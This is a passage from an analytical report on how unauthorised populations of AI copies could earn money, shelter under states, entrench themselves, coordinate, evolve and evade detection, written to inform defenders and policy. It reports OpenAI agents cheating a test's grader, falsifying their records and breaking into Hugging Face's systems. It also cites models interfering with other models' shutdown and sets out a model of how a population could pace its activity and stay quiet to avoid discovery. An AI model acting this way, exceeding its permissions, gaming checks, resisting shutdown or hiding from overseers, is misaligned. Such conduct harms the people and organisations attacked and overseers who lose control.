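The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. It is less clear whether tailoring messages to each person also helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting results, with one study finding a significant benefit and a larger one only a small effect.

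A population of copies could hold a large number of conversations cheaply. At 25 cents an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs about 6 cents, so a million of them would cost about $58,000. The open-weight models it could run itself would probably be somewhat less persuasive than the frontier models in the study. Finding a million strangers willing to chat for 14 minutes would be harder than paying for the conversations, since the study's participants were paid volunteers.

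The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Shifting someone's opinion on a policy question by 13 points is also much less than winning their loyalty. On this evidence, one conversation could win a small donation or a signature on a petition, but winning lasting followers would take regular contact. Many of the users who defended GPT-4o talked to it every day.

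### A protecting state

Only a state could give a rogue population territory where other countries' police have no power. Even a poor country could spare the few megawatts needed to run 46,000 copies. In return, the state might want a share of the population's income or help with hacking.

Criminals already benefit from this kind of shelter. Russian ransomware groups attacked foreign companies for years with little interference at home. But a host can withdraw its protection. In January 2022, Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, one of the best-known groups, at the request of the United States. A population of AI systems would be easier to give up than a group of citizens, because nobody would have to go to prison.

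Protecting an AI population also tends to give the protector control over it. A state that housed the servers could unplug them, and a population that its host can switch off is not rogue. The worrying case is a host that wrongly believes it has control. Copies could spread abroad from its territory while its officials assured other governments that the AIs were contained, and when the officials found out, they might be too embarrassed to ask for help.

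### What makes a population entrenched

A population is entrenched when removing it would do substantial harm, even after everyone knows what it is. For example, in 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder at least $881 million. American prosecutors fined it $1.9 billion but did not bring it to trial. The official in charge explained that, if convicted, the bank would almost certainly have lost its American licence and its future would have been under threat. Prosecutors had the evidence but held back because too many innocent people and businesses relied on the bank.

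Protection of this kind first requires lawful income. Prosecutors can seize property bought with stolen money, even if a registered company now owns it. If a population started with a theft, prosecutors would have a reason to take everything that grew out of it. They would have a weaker case against a population that earned its money by providing a service, because they would have to argue that the owner itself was unlawful. The law on that is unsettled, as the dispute between Bayern and Scherer shows.

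A rogue population would also be harder to remove if many people depended on it. HSBC had roughly a quarter of a million employees, while a population earning $100 million a year could pay about 2,000. Few governments would hesitate to close a business with 2,000 employees if they believed a rogue AI was running it. But if those jobs were all in one small town, the politicians who represent it would care a great deal about keeping them. Customers could protect the population more than staff would. If thousands of small firms kept their accounts with its software, it would be hard to switch off overnight, even if it employed nobody.

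Human allies could defend a rogue population politically, and a company could pay for more defenders. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, points out that corporate personhood has been controversial in America since Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that lets companies spend as much as they like on independent political advertising. A population's company could claim the same right. Some defenders would work unpaid because they sincerely believed that AI systems deserve rights. Even if they lost, a year of litigation and hearings would give the copies a year to move elsewhere.

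However, a company also makes its owner easier to find and punish. Registration produces a filing, an address and a person authorised to receive legal papers. Doing business adds tax returns, payroll and bank statements, which investigators can obtain with one court order. A judge can freeze a company's bank accounts in a day, but nobody can do that to bitcoin if the population holds the keys. The people who signed for the company can go to prison, and many would cooperate with investigators to avoid it. If nobody dares to represent the company in court, it loses by default.

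For a small population, these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits. A few hundred copies with a registered company and a lease are easier to remove than the same copies on scattered machines, because nobody would miss them. The balance changes only when enough people depend on the company that closing it would hurt them badly. The population would have to reach that point before anyone discovered who owned the company, since banks, landlords and most customers would leave once they knew. The AI-run businesses of 2026 are nowhere near this point, and several can't yet cover their rent.

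A rogue population could also entrench itself in an existing business. Many firms already let AI agents handle their purchasing, customer service or accounts. If such agents stopped answering to anyone while the firm kept running, they would have its staff, customers and licences, and a human owner whose name is already on the bank account. That owner might be slow to report the problem, because shutting down the agents would also shut down the firm.

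## Would many copies act as one?

AI agents could take over a firm from inside only if enough of them shared a goal. The arithmetic so far has assumed that the copies in a rogue population do. If each of 10,000 copies instead pushed a decision one way or the other at random, one side would typically outnumber the other by only about 100 copies. If 55% of the copies pushed the same way, the margin would be 1,000. A population's headcount can therefore greatly overstate its power.

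Some harms don't require the copies to act together. Thefts by unconnected copies, for example, still add up. But surviving a determined effort to remove them, or taking power from a government, would require many copies to keep supporting the same projects for months.

Such projects need both coordination and coherence. Copies coordinate when they divide up work, pass on results and avoid interfering with each other. They are coherent when they continue to share goals over time. Traders on a stock exchange coordinate very well without sharing goals, while a thousand people who want the same candidate to win may be very bad at running a campaign.

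OpenAI calls its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The attack provides a good deal of evidence about how agents coordinate, but much less about whether they act coherently.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

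OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that couldn't solve its task used the store to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

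The board mainly attracted agents with tasks that no model has ever solved. According to OpenAI, the test has 198 such tasks out of 898. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the software store |
| 26 June to 5 July | Agents in a security test gain control of the store, and OpenAI takes it offline after an outage |
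| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posts them |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and spread through them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
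| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The attack had already lost most of its momentum when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

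### How well they worked together

One agent with an unusually large computing budget became a kind of manager. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the manager.

The agents also made up rules. An agent could post HOLD to stop others from touching something it was using, or VETO to block a plan. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

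The rules often failed. One agent gave the others 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence for consent. Another posted a HOLD and then found that somebody had overwritten its files anyway. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some results that even very long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. For instance, some agents arranged for details about how the test was graded to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use them.

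Nobody could read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

### What they were after

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Most of the group's later projects were attempts to get around this check, and these led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had no such check, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

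Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could receive more than one label, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

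Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to join. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. These agents had found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat, and were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten copies of a model would join any attack that other copies proposed.

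### Devotion or training?

Amodei described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. Agents did volunteer for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. In one case, the agent approving one asked the volunteer to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead.

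But most of these volunteers had little to lose, so their loyalty was milder than fanaticism. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and many volunteers believed they had already failed because they had seen a calculated flag. One agent with a very large budget hesitated until others persuaded it, and it then reasoned that its prospects were probably near zero anyway. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments dropped out when its turn came, because it thought the danger to its score outweighed what the group would learn.

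The sceptics attribute the behaviour to training. Misra told Gulf News that the agents communicated "because they were rewarded for communicating with each other." OpenAI's account largely supports him. The company had trained the main model, which was an unreleased research model, to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. When that tool was unavailable during training, agents sometimes improvised their own channels and were rewarded for it. In one of the model's training runs, the rate of more serious unauthorised exchanges between agents rose sharply.

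Amodei and Misra mostly address different questions, since training can produce loyalty just as it can produce any other habit. For a rogue population, it matters more whether the habit would last outside the laboratory. The tendency to cooperate is in the weights, so copies would take it with them. However, behaviour also depends on a model's instructions and surroundings, and a rogue population would be free to choose its own instructions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

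One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". I agree with respect to coordination, but the incident is weak evidence of coherence, because the agents all had the same kind of task and the episode lasted only a few days. The agents also gave up almost nothing by sharing, since one agent's success did not lower another's score. Copies that had to pay for their own computing power would have much more reason to come into conflict.

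### What would hold copies together

Copies with the same weights tend to have the same ideas. On the message board, two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, the second apparently unaware of the first. At least three agents discovered how to falsify parts of their own records before another agent publicised a method. Copies that lost contact could therefore still make compatible plans, much as two people who get separated in a town might both go back to the station.

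Similar reasoning could also make cooperation rational for selfish copies. Suppose that each of two copies can spend $1 of computing power to give the other a benefit worth $3. If a copy thinks there is a probability r that the other will make the same choice, its expected gain is 3r − 1 from helping and 3(1 − r) from refusing. Helping is better whenever r is above two-thirds, which is easy to believe of an exact duplicate with the same information. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is valid, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Wijk and colleagues found simpler reasons in the transcripts. Some agents thought that helping was altruistic, and others thought that withholding a discovery would be unfair.

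Models may also side with each other when neither has anything to gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Potter, Crispino and colleagues, tested leading models in staged scenarios where another model faced shutdown. Some interfered with the shutdown, though nobody had told them to protect the other model. Staged scenarios can make such behaviour look more common than it is, but these results suggest that models do not need identical weights to side with each other.

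Shared records could keep a project going after the copies that started it are gone. When the first agent on the message board was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent became the manager. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software store.

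This similarity also makes copies prone to the same mistakes. The mistaken belief about the grader spread through the whole board, and hundreds of agents spent days acting on it. If defenders found a false message that fooled one copy, it would probably fool many others.

### What would pull them apart

Two copies begin to differ as soon as they start work, because each sees only its own conversation, files and results. After a month, one might know that a server is a trap while another is still paying for it. If 46,000 copies each posted ten short messages a day to share what they had learned, they would produce 460,000 messages a day, too many for each copy to read. Copies would have to rely on summaries, and whoever wrote the summaries would have considerable influence over what the population believed.

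Goals can also shift within a single copy. In a 2025 technical report on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. A copy writing 20 tokens a second would pass 100,000 tokens in under an hour and a half. Newer models may well hold out longer, and a copy can reread its instructions, so the result is better evidence that drift happens than of how fast it would happen now.

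*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, examines whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. It measures how much of a model's error varies from one attempt to the next. Failures became more erratic the longer models spent reasoning and acting, and in several settings larger models were more erratic than smaller ones. On this evidence, a lone copy running for months would be more likely to behave erratically than to carry out a steady plan.

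A population can correct erratic mistakes by voting, if the copies are disciplined enough to hold a vote and abide by it. If each copy independently picks the better of two options 60% of the time, a majority of 25 copies picks it about 85% of the time and a majority of 101 copies about 98%. Voting does not correct errors that all copies share, such as the belief about the grader.

Disputes over resources would probably be harder to settle. After somebody overwrote an agent's files in July, the agent suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague, in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase of its reasoning, although little was at stake beyond a test score. If a rogue population lost a third of its income, some copies would have to shut down. The copies could agree that the least useful should go but disagree about which those were.

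A population would also have trouble knowing who its members were. Anyone posting on the July board could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted it had impersonated another by accident, and some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, which was less than 1% of the week's readable messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

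A cryptographic signature can show that two messages came from the same key-holder, but not that the key-holder is still loyal, or that it was ever a rogue AI rather than a police officer running the same open-weight model. Human undercover agents have to imitate criminals for years, while an investigator could start a perfect imitation of a rogue copy in minutes. Infiltration would therefore be one of the easiest ways to divide a population. A careful population could admit only copies its own members had started, but it would then grow more slowly and couldn't recruit assistants already running elsewhere.

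### Variants that spread

Over longer periods, differences between copies could change what the whole population does. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) applies evolutionary theory to AI agents that create successors. Evolution needs only inheritance, variation and unequal reproduction. A copy may inherit its parent's weights, instructions and working notes, and it may revise any of them. Revisions that lead to more descendants become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them.

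Suppose the founders of a population give it a goal that takes up much of each copy's time, and copies with this goal increase by 5% a week. One copy in a hundred has revised its instructions to spend all its time on spreading, and these revised copies increase by 12% a week. They make up about 23% of the population after a year and about 89% after two. The population's growth rate rises from 5% a week to 11% over the two years, although no copy has changed its behaviour in that time. Cadotte proves a general version of this result, in which selection pushes a population's average rate of unauthorised reproduction over a safety limit while each agent's own rate stays fixed.

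Selection also acts on copies' willingness to sacrifice themselves. Biologists explain self-sacrifice among relatives with Hamilton's rule, under which it spreads if the benefit to relatives, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds what the individual loses. Exact copies are as closely related as possible, so a copy that shuts down to save two others leaves more of its own kind than if it had let them be lost. As copies diverge, sacrifice increasingly benefits variants that would not do the same in return. Cadotte points to multicellular organisms, whose cells mostly stay within limits on their own reproduction, and to cancer, in which some cells escape those limits.

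Defenders would also be a selective force, because the copies left would be the ones they are worst at finding. Cadotte compares safeguards to antibiotics, which can kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to start the next infection. If defenders remove half of the noisy copies and a tenth of the quiet ones each month, a population that starts out 99% noisy becomes mostly quiet in about eight months, even if both kinds reproduce equally fast.

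These are mathematical results and examples, and Cadotte doesn't claim that any deployed population has evolved this way. Evidence that one had would need to show that inherited differences affect which agents leave descendants. Unlike bacteria, a population of AI agents can also guard against such evolution by checking that each copied file is identical to the original. If every copy ran the same weights with the same fixed instructions and no memory of its own, there would be no inherited differences for selection to act on. But such copies couldn't learn from experience, and they would keep using methods that defenders had already learned to block.

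Replacing the model would disturb even a strict population. Each time it switched to a better open-weight model, it would pass its goals to a system that somebody else had trained, with different habits and perhaps a greater willingness to obey humans. Copies might therefore refuse to upgrade in order to protect their goals, and be overtaken by rivals that did upgrade.

### Is a divided population safer?

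A small population could die out if it split into hostile groups. In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, 1,000 copies would grow, but three hostile groups of 333 would each fall below the critical size and shrink. Rival groups might also inform on one another, and defenders could reward them for it.

Divisions among rogue AIs don't protect people if the groups are still useful to each other. Cadotte shows that two lineages that would each die out alone can grow when they interact. Suppose each lineage replaces only 80% of its members in every generation, but each copy also does something, such as selling stolen access, that lets the other lineage add 0.3 copies. Two lineages of 100 copies would then both grow to 110 in the next generation. Neither would need to share the other's goals, or even know what they are.

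A divided population would also be harder to remove completely. The agents in July depended on one message board, and OpenAI cut off their main means of communication by disabling 311 repositories in the software store. Ten separate groups would each have their own channel. If defenders had a 90% chance of eliminating each group, independently of the others, their chance of eliminating all ten would be about 35%.

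The same arithmetic applies to bargaining. Governments might prefer to negotiate with a population too entrenched to remove, perhaps by offering it computing power if it stayed out of certain systems. A united population could make such a promise and possibly keep it. If it were split into ten groups, each 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that nobody broke the deal would again be 35%. There might not even be a copy that could negotiate for the rest.

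Whether people are safer when the AI population is divided depends on the kind of harm. Seizing and holding power requires many copies to work towards the same end for a long time, so a divided population is much less likely to manage it. But a single group could do other kinds of harm, such as releasing a disease, and a population with more groups is more likely to contain one reckless enough to do so. A government would have good reason to encourage quarrels between the groups, but it would also have to watch the smallest as closely as the largest.

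## Can it grow without being found?

Governments can only watch small groups closely if somebody has found them. Almost everything that helps a rogue population grow also leaves traces. Thefts have victims, hired workers remember the job, and rented servers produce invoices. A population that avoided all such activities would be very hard to find, but it would have no income and would shrink as its copies ran out of money or lost access to computers.

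### A model of pace and exposure

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let a be the population's pace, meaning how much crime, hiring and buying each copy does in a week, with a = 1 as a moderate level. This activity adds copies at a rate of 0.2a a week, and detection removes 0.1a². Another 5% of copies disappear each week whatever the population does, because passwords expire, machines break and owners install updates. So

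weekly growth rate = 0.2a − 0.1a² − 0.05

| Pace (a) | Copies added | Lost to detection | Other losses | Net change per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5% | −5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% | 5% | +2.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | +5% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 22.5% | 5% | +2.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 5% | −5% |

The population grows fastest at a pace of a = 1, doubling in about 14 weeks. At twice that pace, it adds twice as many copies but loses four times as many to detection, so it shrinks. It grows only at a pace between about 0.29 and 1.71.

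The result depends on detection losses rising with the square of the pace, a. One reason to expect this is that investigators often learn most by connecting incidents. Ten incidents can be paired in 45 ways and twenty in 190, so doubling the activity roughly quadruples the chances to notice a link. If a single trace were enough to find a copy, losses would rise in proportion to the pace. With a loss of 0.1a instead of 0.1a², growth would be 0.1a − 0.05, and the population would always do better by moving faster. Nobody has measured which version better matches how real defenders find AI agents.

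### What better detection achieves

If detection removes 0.25a² instead of 0.1a², no pace gives growth. The best the population can do is a = 0.4, where it adds 8% a week and loses 9%. The turning point is 0.2a², so in this example defenders would have to become twice as good at finding copies. The general formula is

fastest possible growth = g² ÷ (4d) − f

where g is the gain from activity (0.2), d is the strength of detection (0.1) and f is the fixed loss (0.05).

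Because g is squared, cutting the gain by 29% does as much to stop growth as doubling detection. Better passwords, faster software updates and more suspicious payment departments all reduce the gain. Defenders could also double the fixed loss, for example by making access keys expire sooner. The model is therefore a reason to spend on detection, but not to prioritize it over ordinary security.

Counting captured copies is a poor way to judge whether detection is working, because better detection can lead to fewer captures. A population that always moves at its best pace slows down when detection improves. In the original example, it loses 10% of its copies a week to detection, but only 5% once detection is twice as strong.

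Stopping growth also falls far short of eliminating the population. With detection at 0.25a², a population of 1,000 that kept to its best pace would still have about 590 copies after a year.

Crawley and Tanaka suggest that detection could also get stronger as the population grows. Suppose d starts at 0.1 and increases by 0.01 for every thousand copies. Growth then slows to 1.7% a week at 5,000 copies and stops at 10,000, even if computing power is still plentiful.

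### Fast criminals and patient spies

Human intruders face a similar choice between speed and secrecy. Security companies call the number of days between a break-in and its discovery the dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days across the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs under false identities. Intruders using one espionage tool stayed for nearly 400 days.

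If the chance of discovery is the same every week, a median time to discovery of 14 days means that 29% of the remaining undetected intrusions are found each week, and a median of 122 days means about 4%. The illustrative 10% at a = 1 lies between the two. A population that lost copies at the faster rate, on top of the fixed 5%, would have to add 34% a week to stay the same size.

Kutscher says criminals optimise for immediate impact and spies for persistence. Ransomware gangs can't stay hidden for long, because they have to tell the victim about the attack to get paid. They also work faster than they used to. The group that broke in typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group in 2022, and 22 seconds in 2025.

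These figures are consistent with quieter intruders lasting longer, but they don't isolate the effect of pace, because spies also tend to be more skilled and choose different targets. Dwell time covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so it probably understates how long the best-hidden ones last. The longer trend favours defenders, with the median down from 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant (2026) attributes the latest rise largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers.

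In February 2024, the American cyber defence agency CISA and its partners reported signs that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government links to the Chinese state, had kept its access to the networks of some critical infrastructure operators for at least five years (CISA, 2024). According to Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory*, the group's choice of targets did not look like ordinary spying. The agencies believe that it wanted to be in position to disrupt these systems during a crisis or war.

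The hacking group Volt Typhoon shows that intruders can be dangerous for years while doing almost nothing that a victim would notice. But staying hidden takes work, and according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the group kept spending resources on maintaining its access long after it broke in. A government presumably pays for that work, so the group doesn't have to steal from its victims. Unless a state protected it, a rogue AI population would have to fund itself in ways that people might notice.

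### Noticed, but still there

Discovery doesn't always lead to removal. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. In early 2009, a coalition of companies, researchers and internet registries took over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, which largely cut the makers off from their botnet. In 2015, Hadi Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines were still infected, although the makers had abandoned the worm. They also found that national cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference.

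If about six million machines were infected at the peak, Conficker lost an average of only 0.6% of them a week. The worm was widely known, but the owners of the infected machines mostly didn't know or didn't care. In the model, a copy counts as detected only when somebody removes it.

A rogue AI population would be easier to remove than the Conficker worm in that a running language model uses far more of a computer's power, which gives owners a reason to investigate. But it would also be harder to remove because AI copies that lost touch with each other could still make their own decisions, while computers infected with Conficker couldn't do anything new without instructions.

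People can also notice an attack without knowing what is behind it. In May 2026, an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, involved hundreds of packages and forced the site to stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers only later connected it to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Until then, the defenders were dealing with an isolated attack on one site. OpenAI says it is investigating.

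Making such connections requires victims and developers to share what they see. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found in September 2026 that American law doesn't generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Publicly listed companies have four business days to report security incidents that matter to investors. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes American cyber defence as weakening, with staff cuts at CISA, a delayed rule on reporting incidents in critical infrastructure, and the closure in early 2025 of the board that investigated major breaches. However, organisations found the first evidence of a break-in themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% a year earlier.

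### When does computing power stand out?

Computing power is attractive to monitor because it leaves a physical trace. The table uses the earlier middle estimate of ten copies per GPU, eight GPUs and 10 kilowatts per server, and $2.50 per GPU-hour. The last column is my rough judgement of which ordinary customers use that much.

| Copies | GPUs | Power before cooling | Yearly rent | Ordinary customer of this size |
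|---|---|---|---|---|
| 463 | 46 | 58 kilowatts | $1 million | A university group or small start-up |
| 7,600 | 760 | 950 kilowatts | $17 million | A well-funded AI start-up |
| 46,000 | 4,600 | 5.7 megawatts | $100 million | A large AI company |
| 460,000 | 46,000 | 57 megawatts | $1 billion | One of the biggest AI developers |

Power use reveals a population mainly if it runs its own site. Police have long used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis farms, and 58 kilowatts at one address is about as much as 50 American homes use. In a commercial data centre, the same servers would be a small part of a load that the electricity company already expects. Hijacked home computers are more exposed, because a 450-watt graphics card running all day uses about 11 kilowatt-hours, enough to increase a typical American household's electricity use by more than a third.

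A customer's purchases start to attract attention somewhere between several hundred and several thousand GPUs, when providers begin negotiating contracts individually and want to know who the buyer is. That many GPUs could run thousands or tens of thousands of copies, well above the critical size of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's worked example. Monitoring large purchases could therefore limit how big a population gets, but it probably wouldn't stop one from starting to grow.

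### What cloud providers have to ask

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud providers to check who their customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal aimed to prevent malicious use of AI models, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The consultation closed that April, and the Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no further step.

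A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). It covers advanced chips under American export controls in data centres abroad that rent computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The supplier or the data centre needs a licence above a threshold that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance" and calls notably low. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips, or 7,600 copies by the table above.

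The rule was written to restrict China's access to computing power, and it depends on where a customer is based, a test that doesn't fit a group of AI systems well. Its side effects may matter more. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the government expects foreign data centres to check whether any customers come from the listed countries. If a data centre can't or won't give its chip supplier enough information, the supplier has to treat that as a warning sign. A customer with no believable owner would therefore be more likely to attract questions than a year ago.

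India's rules are much broader. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require data centres and cloud companies to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership and reason for hiring the service, and to keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. There is no minimum size, so the rule would in principle cover a population renting six servers. Organisations must also report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours and keep their system logs for 180 days, which is less than half as long as the longest intrusions in Mandiant's cases.

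Rules like India's can't guarantee that the name on an account belongs to whoever controls it, since a population with a company or a paid accomplice could give a real name. The rules would help most after investigators found one account, because they could then search for others with the same owner, address or accomplice. Such records would make it easier to connect incidents, and connecting incidents is what makes detection losses rise so steeply in the model.

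Checks on chips and customers also fail in practice. Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports that Congress has considered bills requiring exported AI chips to report their location, but as of October none had become law. Location tracking could reveal smuggled chips, but not a population renting legally installed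 ones.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that broad identity checks for AI services would threaten privacy, discourage speech and drive researchers away from security work, because regulators would struggle to separate risky work from routine work. It recommends first trying tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practices. The model gives some support to better security practices, since reducing what each break-in yields has a large effect on growth. Tougher penalties would do less, because they would deter only a population's human helpers.

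### Staying small on purpose

A population might choose to stay small and quiet until it has a better model. In the illustration, it could hold its numbers steady at a pace of 0.29 and lose less than 1% of its copies to detection each week, instead of 10%. Or it could live on savings. A hundred copies cost about $220,000 a year to run. The average cryptocurrency theft in 2026, excluding the five largest, would cover that for nearly eight years after half was lost in conversion.

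Low activity would be only weak evidence that a rogue population is weak. Suppose an analyst starts with a 90% chance that no rogue population exists, an 8% chance that a weak and clumsy one does, and a 2% chance that a capable and patient one does. Suppose a clumsy population has a 50% chance of going unnoticed for a year, and a patient one has a 95% chance. After a quiet year, the chance of a clumsy population falls to about 4%, while the chance of a patient one is still about 2%. If a population does exist, the chance that it is the dangerous, patient kind has risen from 20% to 32%. The figures are invented, but a quiet year raises that chance whenever patient populations are harder to notice than clumsy ones.

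But a population that holds steady to avoid being found gives up growth that, at 5% a week, would make it more than twelve times larger after a year. It also gets less practice at earning money and breaking into systems, and learns less about how defenders respond. If it stays below its critical size, it can't replace lost copies through its own efforts and has to rely on savings, which would eventually run out.

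A rogue population would lose less by waiting than a criminal gang would, because the copies could download better open-weight models in the meantime. But a better model wouldn't give them accounts, contacts or access to other people's machines. They would have to build these up quickly later, when a burst of activity would be most likely to attract attention.

The copies would also have to keep agreeing to wait. A few impatient copies could come to outnumber the rest, just as faster-spreading variants could. If 1% of the population grew at 5% a week while the rest held steady, it would make up about 62% of the population after two years. Volt Typhoon's hackers presumably have superiors who can enforce patience, whereas a rogue population would have to police its own members. Defenders would probably catch impatient copies first, so the copies they catch may not be typical of the ones they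 haven't found.

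## Does danger depend on its own power or on its lag behind others?

A population that waited quietly for a year would have a better model at the end of it, but so would the companies and governments defending against it. Whether the wait made it more dangerous depends on whether the threshold for danger is absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability, so the population becomes dangerous once it reaches that level, however far ahead its opponents are. If the threshold is relative, danger depends on how the population compares with its opponents, so a population that improves more slowly than they do becomes less dangerous every year.

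### Abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for absolute thresholds in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion from simple materials instead of scarce uranium or plutonium. Governments would still have had far more bombs than any individual, but cities would have been destroyed anyway, because among millions of people a few would have used theirs.

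Bostrom expects devastation only while states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, and while the world can't solve its largest problems of cooperation. A world with tight enough control over the ingredients might survive even nuclear weapons that were easy to make. Defenders would need a way to prevent an attack, and a better version of the same weapon wouldn't give them one.

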